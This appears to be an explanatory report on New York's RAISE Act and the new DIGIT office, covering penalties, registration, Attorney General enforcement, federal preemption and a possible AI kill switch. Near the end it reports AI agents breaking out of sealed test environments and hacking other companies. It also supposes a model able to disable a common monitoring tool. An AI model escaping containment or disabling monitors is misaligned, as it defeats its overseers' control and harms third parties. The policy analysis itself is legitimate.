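| A large developer does not pay its cost assessment on time | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | A sum equal to the assessment owed |
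| A large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework | Attorney General, in court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| A smaller frontier developer breaks any of its duties | Nobody, under this act | None |

If a large developer files its disclosure statement 30 days late and has not paid a $200,000 assessment, DIGIT could levy $1,000 a day for 30 days, or $30,000, plus the $200,000. Davis Polk describes the daily penalty as applying to late payment too, but section 1428 applies it only to missing filings and uncorrected false information.

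A full year without registering would cost $365,000. A company just above the $500 million threshold earns that much revenue in under seven hours, so the daily penalty is a weak deterrent by itself. The Attorney General could add to it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

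The Attorney General's powers come from *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026), which covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no penalty under it. Members of the public cannot sue over violations of the act. Other laws, such as those on fraud, still apply to everyone.

National Law Review predicted that DFS would examine developers as intensively as it examines financial firms over cybersecurity. The final act gives little support for this, since it contains no express power to inspect a developer, question its staff or test its models. DIGIT could use section 1429 to demand more documents, but it would depend heavily on what companies chose to put in them.

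### Can the office block a model's release?

DIGIT cannot block a release on safety grounds. Section 1428 resembles a licensing rule because it bars an unregistered large developer from operating a frontier model in New York. But unlike a bank regulator, which can refuse a licence to an applicant it considers unfit, DIGIT has no safety test under the RAISE Act to apply to a registration. Even a developer with a dangerous model meets the requirement if it files a complete statement and pays its share.

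A registered developer could find that its new model gives expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon, summarise this in its transparency report, and release the model the same day. If its framework allowed the release, the developer would have complied with the act. If not, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million, but the model would already be in use. The Attorney General might seek a court order under a different law, since the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies intact, but the act itself mentions only monetary penalties.

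Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. Section 1429 is a doubtful basis for this, because the additional requirements it describes all concern information, and a kill switch concerns how a developer builds and runs a model. The legislature would probably have to pass a new law.

### How the regulator's role differs in California

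California's law, SB 53, places largely the same requirements on developers but divides the state's work among more agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, according to the California Legislature, summaries of risk from internal use. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year, and the Attorney General enforces it, according to the Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement. In New York, DIGIT both receives the reports and recommends the updates, so the people proposing changes will have read the confidential evidence.

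California's emergency office can adopt regulations that accept a federal standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but it has no equivalent of section 1429. SB 53 also does not require disclosure statements. To get reports of incidents like the one in July, California's legislature would probably have to amend the law, whereas DIGIT could start by proposing a rule.

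## How is the new AI office being set up, and what could limit it?

DIGIT has a deputy director and a registration website, and large frontier developers must register with it by January 1, 2027. The office made its first full-time hire just over three months before that date.

### From proposal to registration portal

Hochul announced plans for DIGIT in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, a week after the amended RAISE Act reached the legislature. Her plan went well beyond that act. She wanted a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). It would coordinate the state's work on social media, chatbots, algorithmic pricing and AI-generated performers in advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*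 (2026) reported that the office would be part of DFS and enforce a suite of AI rules. Hochul did not explain then what legal authority it would have. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal, saying DIGIT would provide the "clear, consistent framework" that businesses needed.

The office's scope was still undecided six months later. In July, Hochul announced that DIGIT would deal with digital safety and technology in general but would start with advanced AI, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The RAISE Act gives DIGIT powers only over frontier developers, so any broader work would depend on other laws or informal coordination between agencies.

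On September 21, Hochul introduced Marc Gilman as DIGIT's first full-time hire and its deputy director for implementing the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, which Spangler describes as an AI security company. DFS staff with expertise in technology and cybersecurity were already working on the act, and the state expected to hire more full-time staff, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

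DIGIT opened its registration website, the RAISE Portal, on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That gave large developers 52 days to register by January 1, 2027. The deadline is awkward for any company close to the $500 million threshold, because its status in 2027 depends on its 2026 revenue, and 2026 ends only the day before.

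Bot Mutiny points out that the state's announcement did not name any company that must register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic. This is almost certainly right, since both train frontier models and earn far more than $500 million a year. It is unclear whether either has registered, but DIGIT must eventually publish a list.

Other basic facts about the office are unclear. Spangler does not name a director above Gilman or give a budget or staffing target. In her September announcement, Hochul did not say what developers would pay. She was considering further safety measures but did not propose a specific rule or bill that day.

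### How would a case reach the Attorney General?

DIGIT can penalise only registration failures and unpaid fees, so the state Attorney General, Letitia James, will handle the more serious cases. On November 17, James announced a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, James explained in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026).

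Besides its work on the RAISE Act, ASSET will deal with digital scams, privacy and cybersecurity, propose new policies and provide technical expertise for other investigations. It will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users and on the distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. From June 2027 it will also enforce new protections for children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). James has therefore given ASSET some of the work that Hochul's January plan seemed to assign to DIGIT.

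Suppose a large developer has a critical safety incident on March 1 and reports it on March 20. The case could then proceed like this:

1. DIGIT reads the report and sees the gap of 19 days. It cannot tell from this alone whether the company missed the 72-hour deadline, because the clock may have started later than March 1.
2. DIGIT must consider sending the report to the Attorney General, but the decision is its own.
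3. If DIGIT sends it, ASSET tries to establish when the company knew. This would probably take internal emails and logs, which the company need not include in its report.
4. If the evidence is good enough, the Attorney General sues for a civil penalty.

James can act without a referral from DIGIT. Developers publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, so ASSET can look for false or missing statements itself. In September, James's office also publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported. Tips from employees could matter more than referrals from DIGIT, because a company that wants to hide an incident will not report it.

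### Can a financial regulator judge frontier models?

Some of DIGIT's work is ordinary administration, which DFS already does for thousands of firms. Judging what developers submit is harder. Suppose a developer reports in a quarterly summary that its new model gave "limited" help in a test of biological-weapons knowledge. To judge whether that is reassuring, an official would need to know how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers, whether the model could search the internet, and how well people did on the same task without AI. DFS has had little reason to employ people who know to ask these questions.

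The department's leaders have some relevant experience. Asrow worked on emerging risks from AI and other technologies at the Federal Reserve before joining DFS, according to her budget testimony, published by the New York State Assembly. She then spent four years running the DFS division responsible for research and innovation, Insurance Journal reported. In September she said that DIGIT was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks and emerging risks. Gilman has worked on AI, privacy and cybersecurity. Both backgrounds seem better suited to running a reporting system than to assessing whether a model could help build a weapon, so a lot depends on whom DIGIT hires next.

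The state may find more of the technical skill outside DFS. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will test frontier systems independently and train AI safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and other donors gave $30 million towards it. The centre is at Binghamton University, part of the state university system (Daws, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). Its researchers will study whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

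If the centre shares its findings with DIGIT, officials could compare a developer's claims with an outside test, but only for models the centre can access. The RAISE Act does not require companies to hand over unreleased models, so without a voluntary agreement the centre would have to wait until the public could use them. California is trying a different approach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to speed up a system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, StateScoop reported.

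### Do confidential reports help anyone outside the state government?

Bot Mutiny draws attention to the secrecy of incident reports, which are exempt from New York's public records law. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a report might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit, and companies would probably write less if their competitors could read it. But secrecy also makes AI less safe in some ways. If one developer discovers that its model can disable a common monitoring tool, all the other developers using that tool and the researchers who could fix it need to know.

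The act informs the public mainly through DIGIT's yearly report, which must leave out anything that identifies a company. The first report is not due until 2028, so an incident in January 2027 could go undisclosed for a year or more. A lawsuit by the Attorney General could reveal some facts sooner, but only where ASSET thinks a company has broken the law. A developer that reports a serious incident on time and in full has not broken the law, so the public might never learn its name.

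DIGIT can forward information to other government agencies. Narayan proposes using this power to share reports between states through financial regulators' existing platform, and argues that New York would not need a new law to do so. States could save the time and expense of building their own secure systems, and could compare what a developer tells each of them. Because California's deadline is later than New York's, a company might file a brief account in New York and a fuller one in California. Officials with both could see what the company had learned in between, or whether its account had changed. Illinois could become a third participant, since its own law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

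Narayan's plan would help regulators coordinate, but it has some practical difficulties. California's emergency-services agency may not have access to a platform for financial regulators. New York's exemption cannot control how another state applies its own public records law, so DIGIT would want assurances before sending anything sensitive. Even if every state joined, the reports would reach only governments, and other developers and independent researchers would learn nothing from them unless someone published warnings based on the reports.

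### Can a small office keep up?

Probably only a few companies will be involved. If ten large developers register, DIGIT will receive about 40 summaries of internal risk a year. If an analyst needs two weeks to check each one properly, checking them all would take 400 working days, or roughly two full-time jobs. Incident reports and new rules would need more people, but a staff of ten or twenty could plausibly handle the routine work.

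DIGIT's workload could grow quickly if it takes on the broader role that Hochul described in January, and funding could then become a problem. The fees on large developers cover the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the state would presumably have to find other money for work on chatbots or algorithmic pricing. Other states are short of money and staff for AI. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers found in November that 56% of its respondents had no dedicated AI budget and that 75% saw insufficient staffing as a major challenge, StateScoop reported. The survey covered officials who run states' own AI programmes, not regulators, but DIGIT will be recruiting from the same pool of workers. It has an advantage over most of those programmes because it can charge developers for its costs.

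The speed of AI development is a bigger worry than volume. By the time Hochul introduced Gilman, AI agents had in several cases broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Executives of several major AI companies had called for an industry-wide slowdown that same month, Spangler reported. DIGIT will have to learn what a good safety framework looks like while the models those frameworks cover keep changing. A summary covering three months may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

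### The federal challenge

The federal government could limit DIGIT more than any staff shortage could. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. Axios reported that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later, and according to CIO Dive, it was the first state AI law enacted after the order.

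The executive order cannot repeal state laws, though StateScoop describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. To stop DIGIT, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the RAISE Act is unlawful, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it. Neither Spangler in September nor StateScoop in November mentions a lawsuit against the act. Even if New York eventually won such a suit, a judge might suspend parts of the act while the case went on.

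Congress could settle the matter more decisively. In June, state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Congress to oppose the Great American AI Act, which they warned would override state AI laws. The proposal would also authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In mid-November it was still a discussion draft and had not been formally introduced. James had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would have restricted states' AI safeguards.

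The White House objects that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", as an official wrote to Spangler. The official added that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". She had given a more specific answer when she signed the act, saying that New York was building on California's law to create a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to CIO Dive.

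Hochul's answer is fairly strong for the act as it stands. A developer that complies with California's law has already done most of what New York requires, and the main extra burdens are registration, fees and a shorter deadline for incident reports. DIGIT can accept a federal standard for those reports if a suitable one appears. But it can also write further rules, and each one would weaken Hochul's answer. For example, requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment could make the act more useful, but it could also give the White House a better example of conflicting state laws.

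### Might New York require a shutdown switch?

The AI "kill switch" that Hochul mentioned in September, which would shut a system down, is still only a possibility. Newsom has made similar proposals in California. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down an AI system, Spangler reported.

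New York would probably need a new law for this, and Hochul may soon have a chance to propose one. On November 24, as she signed a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys with AI chatbots, she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).
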